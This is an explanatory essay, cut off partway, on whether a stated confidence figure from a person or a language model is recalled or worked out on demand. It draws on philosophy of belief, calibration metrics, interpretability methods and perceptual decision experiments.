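# Is stated numerical confidence a stored judgement or a reconstruction? Evidence from people and language models

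## What does it mean for a stated probability to be stored or reconstructed?

Stated confidence is a probability or level of certainty that a person or a language model gives in words or figures, such as "70% sure" or "almost certain". Psychologists collect such statements to study how well people judge their own knowledge, and doctors, intelligence analysts and professional forecasters give them to people who have decisions to make. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also give them on request. Users can't see the internal probabilities of most commercial models, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), so they often ask the model how certain it is. The speaker may work out the answer only on hearing the question, although it is natural to assume that the answer reports a judgement already formed.

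Suppose a friend asks Ruth for the capital of Australia, and she says Canberra. The friend asks how sure she is, and she says 70%. That figure could have at least five origins.

Ruth may simply remember the number. If the question came up at a quiz last week and she decided then that she was 70% sure, she can repeat that figure. This is a *stored number*, a specific probability formed earlier and remembered. Perhaps more often, she had no figure in mind, but "Canberra" came to her with some degree of confidence, which she expressed as a percentage when her friend asked. This is a *stored signal*, a graded internal state that forms before anyone asks about confidence and is converted into a number on request.

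Or Ruth may have had no degree of confidence in mind until her friend asked. She then considered that Sydney is the bigger city, that she vaguely remembers a planned town with a parliament in it, and that she usually gets about two in three of these questions right. In that case her 70% is a *reconstruction*, a fresh estimate made from evidence, memory or cues when she is asked. If she starts from the answer she has already given and looks for a number or reasons to fit it, the reconstruction is a *rationalisation*. Having said Canberra aloud, she would look foolish saying 30%, and the facts that occur to her are the ones that favour Canberra. If she had said Sydney, she would have arrived at 70% for Sydney. Her 70% may also be a *default number*, a habitual value that barely changes from one question to the next, even across subjects.

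These origins can mix. Ruth might have a stored signal but report it using only 50, 70 and 90, in which case much of the number's apparent precision comes from habit. A reconstruction can also use a stored signal as one of its inputs. In mixed cases, it is more useful to ask what made this number differ from the one she would have given to another question.

Calling a probability "stored" also implies something about memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* describes a storehouse view, on which stored items may degrade or become hard to reach but otherwise do not change. On this view, if Ruth stored 70%, she should later recall 70%, recall it vaguely, or be unable to recall it. If she learns that Canberra was right and then recalls having been 90% sure, some process other than storage has affected what she recalls.

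### When the signal arises and what information it carries

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask separately when a language model computes its confidence and what that confidence represents. Discussions of confidence often merge these two questions, and separating them is just as useful in Ruth's case.

Her signal could arise before the answer, as a sense that she knows this one or that one city is much more likely than the others. It could arise after the request, when her friend's "how sure are you?" sets her thinking. It could also arise between the two, if she says Canberra and then, before her friend says anything more, remembers a news photograph of the parliament there or feels a twinge of doubt. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, review evidence that the brain continues to weigh a choice after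 making it, and Kumaran and colleagues report a confidence signal in the same interval inside language models. "Confidence forms after the answer" is therefore a much weaker finding than "confidence forms because somebody asked", although the phrase "post hoc" is used for both.

The signal might reflect how strongly the evidence favoured Canberra over Sydney, how quickly the name came, how familiar the topic felt, or a check of the answer against other things Ruth knows. We cannot infer which of these it reflects from when it forms. A signal that forms in the pause might preserve only the strength of the original recollection, or it might draw on the photograph, which played no part in her choice. A number that she works out after the request might also rest only on repeating the same recollection.

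Theorists of decision-making describe this difference in content as one between first-order and second-order confidence. First-order confidence comes directly from the evidence that drove the choice, so whatever made Ruth say Canberra also determines how sure she is of it. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice, which may use partly different information. According to Kumaran and colleagues, a second-order system can therefore recognise that an answer it has committed to is probably wrong, whereas a purely first-order system cannot, because a single signal determines both the answer and the confidence. However, detecting errors may not require a separate evaluation, because evidence of the original kind can keep arriving after the choice and count against it. In simulations by Desender and colleagues, simply continuing the first weighing of evidence detected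 errors as well as a separate process for judging accuracy did.

The origin of a stated probability does not guarantee its accuracy. Someone who learned from a bad atlas that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a strong stored signal for a wrong answer. A stored number can also be out of date, while a reconstruction can use things the person has learned since. Even a rationalised estimate of 70% will sometimes be about right.

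A person can also store an answer without having any usable confidence in it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, discuss a much-debated example from the 1960s, the unconfident examinee. In their version, Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" feeling that she is guessing. If someone had asked her how likely her answer was to be right, she might well have said 10%. Rose and Schaffer think that her answer still came from memory, and that panic merely blocked her normal access to it. If they are right, her 10% would have been an honest report of how she felt but a poor guide to what she remembered.

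### Having a probability and being ready to form one

How to judge Kate's case depends on what it takes to hold a belief that is not currently in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual distinction, in which a belief is occurrent while the person is actively thinking it and dispositional the rest of the time. For example, a man who believes plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about them holds that belief dispositionally most of the time.

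Robert Audi's 1994 article *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* draws a further distinction between a dispositional belief, which a person already has, and a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form the belief when the matter comes up. If Ruth knows her capitals, she believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia even while asleep. She has presumably never considered whether the word "Canberra" has fewer than twenty letters, but she would say yes as soon as somebody asked. She would answer both questions promptly, so a prompt answer does not show that she already held the belief. Similarly, she might say 70% today, tomorrow and next week because she is reliably disposed to arrive at that figure, without having held it before she was asked.

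Philosophers disagree about how much to count as already believed. Many say that a person who explicitly believes there are eight planets also implicitly believes there are fewer than nine and fewer than ten, because these follow so quickly from the stored belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that quickness is a matter of degree, so this test gives no sharp boundary between what someone implicitly believes and what she could merely work out. Rose and Schaffer define dispositional belief broadly, as information available to the mind for endorsement, and they allow that a normal person may have infinitely many such beliefs, including sums she has never considered. On Audi's distinction, many of these would be only dispositions to believe. This narrower usage seems preferable for stated probabilities, because on the broader one Ruth already believed nearly any figure she can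 produce quickly, which leaves little to investigate.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave an account of degrees of belief that does not need a figure in anyone's head. In his essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he argued that a degree of belief cannot be the intensity of a feeling, since people feel next to nothing about the things they take most for granted. He proposed to measure it by how far a person is prepared to act on the belief. One of his illustrations is a traveller at a fork in the road who thinks one way likelier to be right but could cross a field to ask. Let *r* be the value of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of ending up at the wrong one, *p* the traveller's degree of belief in the favoured road, and *c* the cost of the walk across the field. Going straight on is worth *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Asking first secures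 the right road and is worth *r* − *c*. The traveller is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

*p* = 1 − *c* / (*r* − *w*).

If the right destination is worth 100 units more than the wrong one, and the traveller would accept losing up to 30 units on the walk but no more, then *p* is 0.7. The traveller behaves like someone who is 70% sure, but may never have thought of a percentage. A degree of belief in this sense can exist before anyone asks for it without being a stored number. The account leaves open whether the traveller acts on a stored signal or weighs things up afresh at each fork. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey abandoned the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes. On that view, a probability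 describes a pattern in someone's choices, and a stated number may not correspond to any inner quantity.

Ramsey's traveller is estimating whether a road is the right one, Ruth is judging an answer she has just given, and a forecaster who puts the chance of a government falling by Christmas at 70% is estimating the probability of a future event. Ruth's answer was already right or wrong when she gave it, and producing it left traces that bear on whether it was right, such as how quickly Canberra came to mind and whether Sydney also came to mind. The forecaster's only answer is the probability itself, so a stored signal could exist only if the forecaster had already thought about the government's prospects or something close to them. The scales also differ. Someone who picks the likelier of two options should be at least 50% sure of the pick, while an event can have any probability from 0 to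 100%. Forecasters should also revise their estimates as news comes in, so a perfectly remembered 70% from March may be a bad forecast in June. We therefore need separate evidence before applying findings from quiz questions to forecasts.

### Calibration and discrimination

We can't judge from one answer whether 70% was a good number. Someone who is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia is correct, but they should be right about only 70% of the answers they give with that confidence. Researchers therefore score many answers together and measure two properties. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

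Say that Ruth answers ten questions, gives 90% for five of them and 60% for the other five, and gets six right in all.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

She is overconfident at both levels. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, where 0 is perfect calibration.

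The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The score is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, in their main experiments. Ten answers are too few for a real assessment, since one different result in a group of five changes the group's share of right answers by 20 percentage points.

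One score can be perfect while the other is poor. If Ruth had said 60% every time, her ECE would be zero, because she was right six times in ten, but her AUROC would be 0.5. A default number can be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. If she had said 20% for each right answer and 10% for each wrong one, her AUROC would be 1 and her ECE 0.52. An excellent stored signal would produce scores like these if she had no idea how to turn it into percentages.

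### How a language model produces an answer and a number

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It processes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long vector of numbers for that token, called its activation. Within a layer, attention brings in information from the activations of other tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

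These probabilities measure confidence without asking the model to state it. If the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers usually work with logarithms, and often average over the tokens so that long answers are not penalized for their length. This log-probability confidence is first-order, since it comes from the same quantities that selected the answer. It measures how likely the model was to write those particular words, and a model that is confident of a fact may still divide its probability among several ways of phrasing it. The difference is greater for a forecast, where the probability of the token "70" is the chance that the model writes 70 and does not directly measure how likely the government is to fall.

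In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a text contains a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, the activation at the line break depends only on the question and the answer, so any confidence signal there must have formed without the request. Kumaran and colleagues distinguish cached retrieval, in which the model forms such a signal and reads it out later, from just-in-time computation, in which the model works out its confidence only where it has to state it. Their experiments favour cached retrieval.

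The argument depends on whether the request for a confidence rating comes before or after the line break. If the opening instructions ask for an answer and a confidence rating together, a signal at the line break might be a response to that request. Experiments on people nearly always have this problem, because a participant who has rated her confidence on ten questions expects to be asked again on the eleventh.

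## What tests can tell a stored judgement from a reconstructed one?

Researchers can keep people from anticipating a question about confidence by asking it without warning. But this works only once per person, and brain recordings are so noisy that researchers usually average over many trials from each participant. With a language model, researchers can use this method on every trial, because they can start each one with no record of earlier questions.

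Looking for an early signal is one of seven kinds of test that help to show where a stated probability comes from. For each kind, the table gives the result to expect if the speaker had already formed the judgement, either as a number or as a signal, and the result to expect if she works it out when asked.

| Test | Stored judgement | Reconstruction | What can mislead | People or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
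| Look for a signal before the request | A signal that tracks the later rating already exists | No signal specific to confidence exists yet | The signal may play no part in the rating | Both, with exact timing only in models |
| Disturb or block the signal | The rating changes | The rating survives if the question and answer remain available | Backup routes can hide an effect, and abnormal states can create one | Models, and people only crudely |
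| Supply new information after the answer | The report of earlier confidence stays the same | The report moves towards the new information | The speaker may report her present confidence | Both |
| Obtain a rating before that information arrives | The early rating makes little difference later | The early rating steadies the later report | The early rating creates a stored number | Both, but it always leaves a memory in people |
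| Ask again | The same number, perhaps with noise | The number varies with what comes to mind | Readout can be noisy, and people remember their first reply | Both |
| Reword the question or substitute the answer | Rewording changes little, and confidence stays tied to the original answer | The number follows the new wording or the new answer | The new wording may change the meaning | Both |
| Compare the report with an outside observer's guess | The speaker can do better than the observer | The observer may do as well from the same visible material | A reconstruction can also use private memories | Both |

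Researchers can replace a signal at one chosen point in a model, or take a rating from it and then remove every trace of having done so. They can't do either with people. But they need people to test what remains in memory after three weeks, because a model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it into the text.

A default number looks like a stored judgement on most of these tests. Someone who always says 70% will repeat it exactly, ignore new information and give the same figure however the question is worded. Checking first that the person's numbers differ between questions helps rule this out.

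### Finding a signal and showing that it is used

Researchers look for a confidence signal in a language model by recording the activation at a chosen token for many questions and training a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. They choose the weights that best predict, say, the confidence the model goes on to state, then test the probe on new questions.

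If the probe succeeds, information about confidence is *decodable* at that token, meaning that an outsider could work it out from the activation. The model may still not use that information in its later computation. Similarly, a friend might be able to tell from Ruth's face how sure she is, but Ruth doesn't use her own expression to arrive at 70%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, had already named the disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method.

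Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in one case. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, factual statements to label true or false and told it to answer deceptively. They then split its activations into thousands of component features and ranked these both by how closely they lined up with an existing truth probe and by how much small changes in them would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The larger figures are not very surprising, since the researchers chose those features partly for their influence on the output. The 6% is more informative, because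 those features mattered a great deal to the probe and yet removing them changed few answers.

Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. Probes could easily recover the count from final-layer activations, but replacing those did not change it. Failing to find a confidence signal with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

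Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region whose neurons track the evidence for a choice as it accumulates. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reviews work in which silencing these neurons had no effect on decisions about the direction of motion. So if a brain recording shows a signal that rises with a participant's later confidence rating, we can't assume that the participant used that signal to produce the rating.

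### Interventions and abnormal states

A researcher can test whether a signal affects the rating by changing the signal. In a language model, *steering* pushes an activation in the direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers, *patching* replaces it with an activation from another run, and *attention blocking* stops one token from drawing on another. Suppose the model is confident about Canberra, and a researcher replaces the activation at the line break after the answer with one from a question where the model was unsure. If the rating falls even though the model can still read the question and answer, something at the line break affects the rating. The researcher also needs to try a replacement from an equally confident answer, since any foreign activation might disrupt the model.

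Intervention gives stronger evidence than decoding, but both positive and negative results can mislead. When an intervention has no effect, the system may have reached the same rating by another route. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that attempts to disturb the lateral intraparietal area have had mixed results. One reason, as the title states, is that the deficits are compensated. In language models, Kumaran and colleagues point out that blocking attention at some layers does not remove information that passed between the tokens at earlier layers. They therefore advise caution about null results. This caution applies to their own case against just-in-time computation, which rests partly on finding that a block made little difference.

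When an intervention does have an effect, it may have put the system in a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the natural activations for one category fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre and so outside the disc of natural activations.

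Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. Others can activate normally dormant pathways, which can even produce the result the researcher expected. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see light, but that doesn't show that they normally see by pressure. Researchers disagree about how often these methods activate dormant pathways in language models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites one group that demonstrated success through a dormant pathway and another that questioned how common such cases are in practice.

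Kumaran and colleagues checked for abnormal states by measuring the angle between altered and unaltered activations, and found it within the natural range. This is only partly reassuring, because activations from different questions nearly always scored at least 0.997 against each other, where 1 means the same direction. A small but important departure might therefore not show up. Their comparison with the next token is more persuasive, because disturbing that token's activations by a similar amount had almost no effect on the rating.

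Experimenters cannot replace a single confidence signal in a person. They could give a participant a distracting task straight after she answers, but that would also interfere with her attention and her memory of the question. If her rating changed, we would not know whether the cause was a disrupted confidence signal, attention or memory.

### Information that arrives after the answer

Suppose Ruth answers a question, and a friend tells her she was right before asking how sure she had been. If she retrieves a stored 70%, the news should make no difference. If she works out her earlier confidence from how obvious the answer seems now, she may say 90%. Psychologists use this design when they give eyewitnesses feedback on an identification, and in hindsight studies, where participants learn the outcome before recalling what they had expected.

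The experimenter has to ask Ruth how sure she was in March, and Ruth has to understand that the question is about March, because she could reasonably be surer now. A forecaster who gave a government a 70% chance of falling could likewise have changed that estimate after reading the news. Even when the question is understood, a shift shows only that the later report is a reconstruction, because Ruth may have had a stored number and forgotten it.

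Averages can also hide what individuals do. If 70% of participants repeat a stored figure of 70 and the rest reconstruct a figure of 90, the average report is 76, the same as if every participant had moved up six points from 70. Researchers can tell these cases apart by counting how many people repeat their original figure exactly, but only if that figure was recorded.

One test is to ask only some participants for a rating before they all receive news that could sway their judgement. If people form a stable judgement without being asked, both groups should resist the news about equally well. If they would otherwise reconstruct it, the early raters should resist better because they have a number to go back to. But that number may exist only because the experimenter asked for it, so resistance among early raters shows that people can remember a figure they have stated, not that they had one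 all along. Stating a judgement can also affect later ones. *The samplr package*, which describes software for modelling human judgement, mentions that making a choice sometimes pulls later estimates towards it and sometimes pushes them away.

Researchers can measure a language model's initial confidence without leaving it a memory of the measurement, which Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, call "something impossible in human participants". They took the model's initial confidence from the probabilities it gave to the answer options, then continued the conversation with advice that agreed with the answer, contradicted it or was neutral. The model's text contained no record of the measurement. They measured log-probability confidence, but the same approach works for stated confidence if the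 researcher asks for a rating in one copy of the conversation and gives the advice in another.

### Asking again

A person who has stored a number should give the same one when asked again, while a person who works it out each time may not. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people's probability judgements vary between occasions, even when they have learned nothing new. One of the questions in that research is how likely it is to rain on a random day in England.

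Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) suggest in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people may estimate a probability by bringing a few instances to mind and seeing how often the event occurs among them, rather than by representing probabilities explicitly. Their full model also moderates the extreme estimates that small samples tend to give, but the simple version is enough to show how the repeat test works.

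Suppose a person draws 10 independent mental samples of English days, each with a 0.7 chance of being rainy, and reports the share that are. For *n* samples with underlying value *p*, the standard deviation of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = √0.021 ≈ 0.145.

An answer of 60% or 80% would therefore be quite ordinary. Now suppose that it really rains on 60% of days, so that the person's samples have a constant bias of 0.10. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

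0.10² + 0.021 = 0.031.

If the person gives a second estimate from 10 new samples and we average the two, the variance halves but the bias remains:

0.10² + 0.0105 = 0.0205.

The error falls by about a third. If the person had instead stored the first estimate and repeated it, the average would equal the first estimate and the error would still be 0.031. Between these two cases, the estimates may be partly correlated. If their correlation is *r*, the variance of their average is 0.021 × (1 + *r*) / 2.

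| Source of the two estimates | Error of one | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sets of samples | 0.031 | 0.0205 |
| Two sets whose estimates correlate at 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.0258 |
| One stored number, repeated exactly | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| One stored signal at 0.7, read out each time with independent noise of 0.145 | 0.031 | 0.0205 |

The errors in the first and last rows are the same but have different origins. In the last row, the person's signal doesn't change, and all the variation comes from turning it into a percentage. Noise in confidence reports is realistic, since *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* finds about as much of it in confidence judgements as in the choices themselves. A gain from averaging therefore rules out exact repetition of a stored number, but the person could still have a stored signal.

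The amount of variation at different points on the scale gives some further help. If each estimate is the proportion of 10 samples, its standard deviation should be 0.158 for an underlying value of 0.5 and only 0.095 for 0.9. Sanborn and colleagues report that repeated human estimates vary most near the middle of the scale, and that adding the same amount of bell-shaped noise everywhere does not reproduce this. Their finding counts against the simplest kind of noisy readout. But if a stored signal is in log odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against), constant noise on that scale will also shrink near 0 and 100% when the signal is converted into a percentage.

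Stable answers are ambiguous too. If Ruth reconstructs 70% on Monday, she may remember that number and repeat it on Tuesday. She then has a stored number, but only because somebody asked on Monday. Practice can also make fresh estimates stable. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), participants estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice trials with feedback, their estimates varied so little that averaging them brought no benefit. The participants more plausibly learned a better way to estimate than remembered a stock of numbers.

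The instructions also matter. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) found that averaging two guesses improved accuracy, but they had asked participants to make the second guess different from the first. This ruled out exact repetition, which would have been the clearest sign of a stored number.

Running the same text through a language model again can't show whether its confidence was stored or reconstructed. With random token selection turned off, the model will normally give the same rating every time, whether it retrieves its confidence or computes it on request. With random selection on, the ratings may vary, but only because each is drawn at random from the same probabilities. A useful repeat test therefore has to change something in the text. Kumaran and colleagues compared ratings from the run in which Gemma produced an answer with ratings from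 a later run that showed it the question and answer. The two sets correlated at 0.63, a moderate agreement that could arise from either stored or reconstructed confidence.

### Changing the question or the answer

A forecaster who has stored a probability that the government will fall by Christmas should give the same figure if the question adds examples, such as "through a lost vote, a resignation or any other cause". If she works out the figure by imagining ways it could happen, the examples may affect which ones she imagines, and so change her answer. *The samplr package* describes such an effect, in which people give lower probabilities when the question mentions unlikely examples than when it mentions likely ones.

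A respondent may take an odd example as a hint about what the question means, and so answer a different question. Changing the response scale raises another problem, since someone with a stable confidence signal may translate it differently into percentages and into phrases such as "very likely". Researchers should therefore change the description of the event and the response scale separately. Kumaran and colleagues tried both verbal and numerical scales but did not test small paraphrases. They also leave open whether telling a model to respond "confidently" would change the signal itself or only its translation into a rating.

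Substituting the answer is mainly a test for rationalisation. Suppose Ruth writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and an experimenter secretly changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" and asks how sure she is of what she wrote. If her confidence is tied to "Canberra", she should object or give a low figure. If she rationalises, she may say 70% and explain that Sydney is the biggest city. But she might also say 70% because she remembers giving that figure earlier and hasn't noticed the change. It helps to have her separately rate "Sydney" as a stranger's answer. If she gives it 20% as a stranger's and 70% as her own, her belief that she gave the answer is affecting her rating, through either rationalisation or memory of the earlier figure.

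A careful reconstruction would give Sydney a low figure, and so would a stored signal for Canberra, so the test is poor at separating the two. In language models, changing the answer in the text also makes the model compute new activations for the new answer and everything after it. A signal at the following line break would then concern Sydney, so a fall in the rating is compatible with both cached retrieval and just-in-time computation.

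### Comparing the speaker with an outside observer

If Ruth has access to a private signal, she should be able to judge her answers better than someone who sees only the questions and what she said. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) explain why an accurate self-report is not enough to show introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly say that he has a fever, but so could anyone else who read it. They count a model's report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, a researcher who trained a probe on thousands of answers might outperform the model even if the model had special access to its own states.

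For stated confidence, the observer can estimate the chance that each of Ruth's answers is right, and we can compare discrimination, which is how well each set of ratings separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If Ruth's ratings do this better, she is probably using something the observer lacks. The observer should know about as much geography as Ruth does, because a geographer would easily do better than her, and that result wouldn't tell us anything about her access to her own memory. If the two do equally well, Ruth may be relying on the same visible cues as the observer, or she may have a private signal that adds nothing to them.

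Researchers who compare a model with an outsider need a different model of similar ability, because a second copy of the same model, given the same text, computes the same activations and so has the same signal. Song and colleagues made such comparisons for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. This tells us little about confidence, because temperature is applied only after the model has computed its scores for the next token, and any confidence signal would be among the activations that produce those scores.

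Even a clear advantage for the speaker over observers does not show when she formed her judgement. Ruth may work out her 70% only when her friend asks how sure she is, using her memory of a school atlas that no observer has seen.

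## When people choose between two alternatives, does their confidence form with the choice or after it?

Psychologists can tell most precisely when confidence forms by studying simple visual choices, because they control when the evidence begins and can record when the person responds. With a quiz question, they don't know when Ruth's memory starts to supply evidence for Canberra. In the most common visual task, participants watch a cloud of dots on a screen. Some dots move together to the left or right while the rest move randomly, and participants have to say which way the cloud is moving. The answer is easy if half the dots move together and nearly a guess if 3% do.

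### How evidence adds up to a choice

Most theories of these choices are based on *evidence accumulation*. At each moment the brain gets a small piece of evidence from the display for left or right, but the evidence is noisy, so some pieces point the wrong way. The brain keeps a running total, adding evidence for right and subtracting evidence for left. If the dots are moving right, the total fluctuates but tends to rise. Its average rate of change is called the *drift*. The person commits to "right" when the total reaches an upper bound and to "left" when it reaches a lower bound. Stronger motion produces a larger drift, which makes choices faster and more accurate. Errors occur when a run of misleading evidence carries the total to the wrong bound.

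On this account, a person who read her confidence from the total at the moment of choice would be equally sure of her correct and incorrect answers. If the bounds are +1 and −1, for example, the total is +1 whenever she chooses right and −1 whenever she chooses left, so the evidence for the chosen side is always 1, whether or not the choice is correct. Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) simulated a network of this kind in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* and found that confidence read out at the moment of choice distinguished correct from incorrect choices at about chance level.

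Pleskac and Busemeyer's *Two-Stage Dynamic Signal Detection* (2010) avoids the problem by letting evidence accumulate after the choice. The dots are still moving right, so the drift is still +0.5. One second after the choice, the total has risen on average from 1 to 1.5 if the choice was correct, or from −1 to −0.5 if it was wrong. The evidence for the chosen side is now 1.5 after a correct choice but only 0.5 after an error, so confidence read from this later total will usually be higher for correct choices.

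We can work out how much the delay helps by adding noise whose standard deviation is 1 after one second and grows with the square root of time. With these values, the person chooses correctly 73% of the time.

| Time since the choice | Average evidence for the chosen side after correct choices | After errors | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 s | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
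| 1 s | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 4 s | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.92 |

If the person also knows how hard the task is, her calibrated confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is the evidence for the chosen side. Her confidence is 73% at the moment of choice, when *x* is 1. It rises to 82% if *x* rises to 1.5 and falls to 62% if *x* falls to 0.5. It drops below 50% only if *x* becomes negative, which means the evidence favours the other side and she should think she has made a mistake. One second after the choice, *x* will be negative for 31% of her errors and 7% of her correct choices.

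Desender and colleagues point out that, even if the display has disappeared by the time a person chooses, later evidence can still come from signals that the visual system has not finished processing or from a short-term memory of the display. They also note that people commit to a choice slightly before their hand or eyes move, so some "post-decisional" evidence can arrive before any visible response.

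### Signs of confidence at the moment of choice

The example above assumes that every trial is equally hard and that the running total is the only basis for confidence. Neither is true of the best-known experiment supporting the view that confidence forms with the choice. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two monkeys to report the direction of moving dots by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink and an error earned nothing. The dots moved for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, after which the monkey had to wait more than a second before responding. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared during the wait, at least half a second after the dots vanished. Looking at this target earned a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the reward for a correct answer, so a monkey that was unsure did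 better by choosing it.

The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion had been weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were right more often than on equally difficult trials where it wasn't offered. They must therefore have responded to something about the individual trial besides the difficulty of the display.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, where firing rates follow the accumulation of evidence. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, these neurons fired at intermediate rates before the target for that reward appeared. A mixture of high and low rates could also produce an intermediate average, but the rates would then have varied more from trial to trial than they did. The speed at which firing rose or fell while the dots were moving also predicted whether the monkey would later opt out. A graded signal related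 to confidence therefore existed before the monkey knew whether it could opt out. However, the monkeys had learned that they could opt out on half of all trials, so they had a good reason to track their uncertainty.

Kiani and Shadlen's explanation uses the same running total for the choice and for confidence. The total can vary at the moment of choice because the dots often vanish before it reaches either bound, and the monkey then chooses the side that the total favours. Elapsed time also helps in judging confidence when trials differ in difficulty. Suppose half the trials in the example have a drift of 2 instead of 0.5. The person will be right on 98% of the easy trials and 73% of the hard ones. A total that reaches the bound quickly probably comes from an easy trial, so it deserves more confidence than one that gets there slowly. Kiani and Shadlen fitted a model of this kind to how often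 the monkeys opted out and how accurate they were when they weren't offered that option. The model closely predicted how accurate the monkeys were when they were offered the option and declined it.

Individual neurons may carry information about accuracy that is lost in their total. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, analysed recordings of between 54 and 203 parietal neurons at a time while two monkeys judged moving dots. Averaged over the neurons that favour the chosen target, activity reaches much the same level just before every choice, as the theory requires. But some of these neurons fired more after strong motion and others after long deliberation. By weighting the neurons separately, the researchers could predict from activity just before the eye movement whether the choice was correct, with an AUROC of 0.72. My bound of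 1 is therefore a fair description of the average, but activity across the population can still be used to tell many correct choices from errors.

These monkeys never had a chance to express confidence, so we don't know whether they used the information. We also don't know whether Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys used the neurons that were recorded, especially since silencing this area had no effect on choices about motion direction in the work described in the previous section. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* provides causal evidence from an earlier stage of visual processing. It reports that using light to suppress neurons in a motion-sensitive visual area biased both choices and confidence, but only transiently. This supports the view that choice and confidence draw on a common source of evidence, but two-stage theories also predict it, because on those theories the evidence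 that arrives after the choice comes from the same source.

### Confidence signals when nobody asks for a rating

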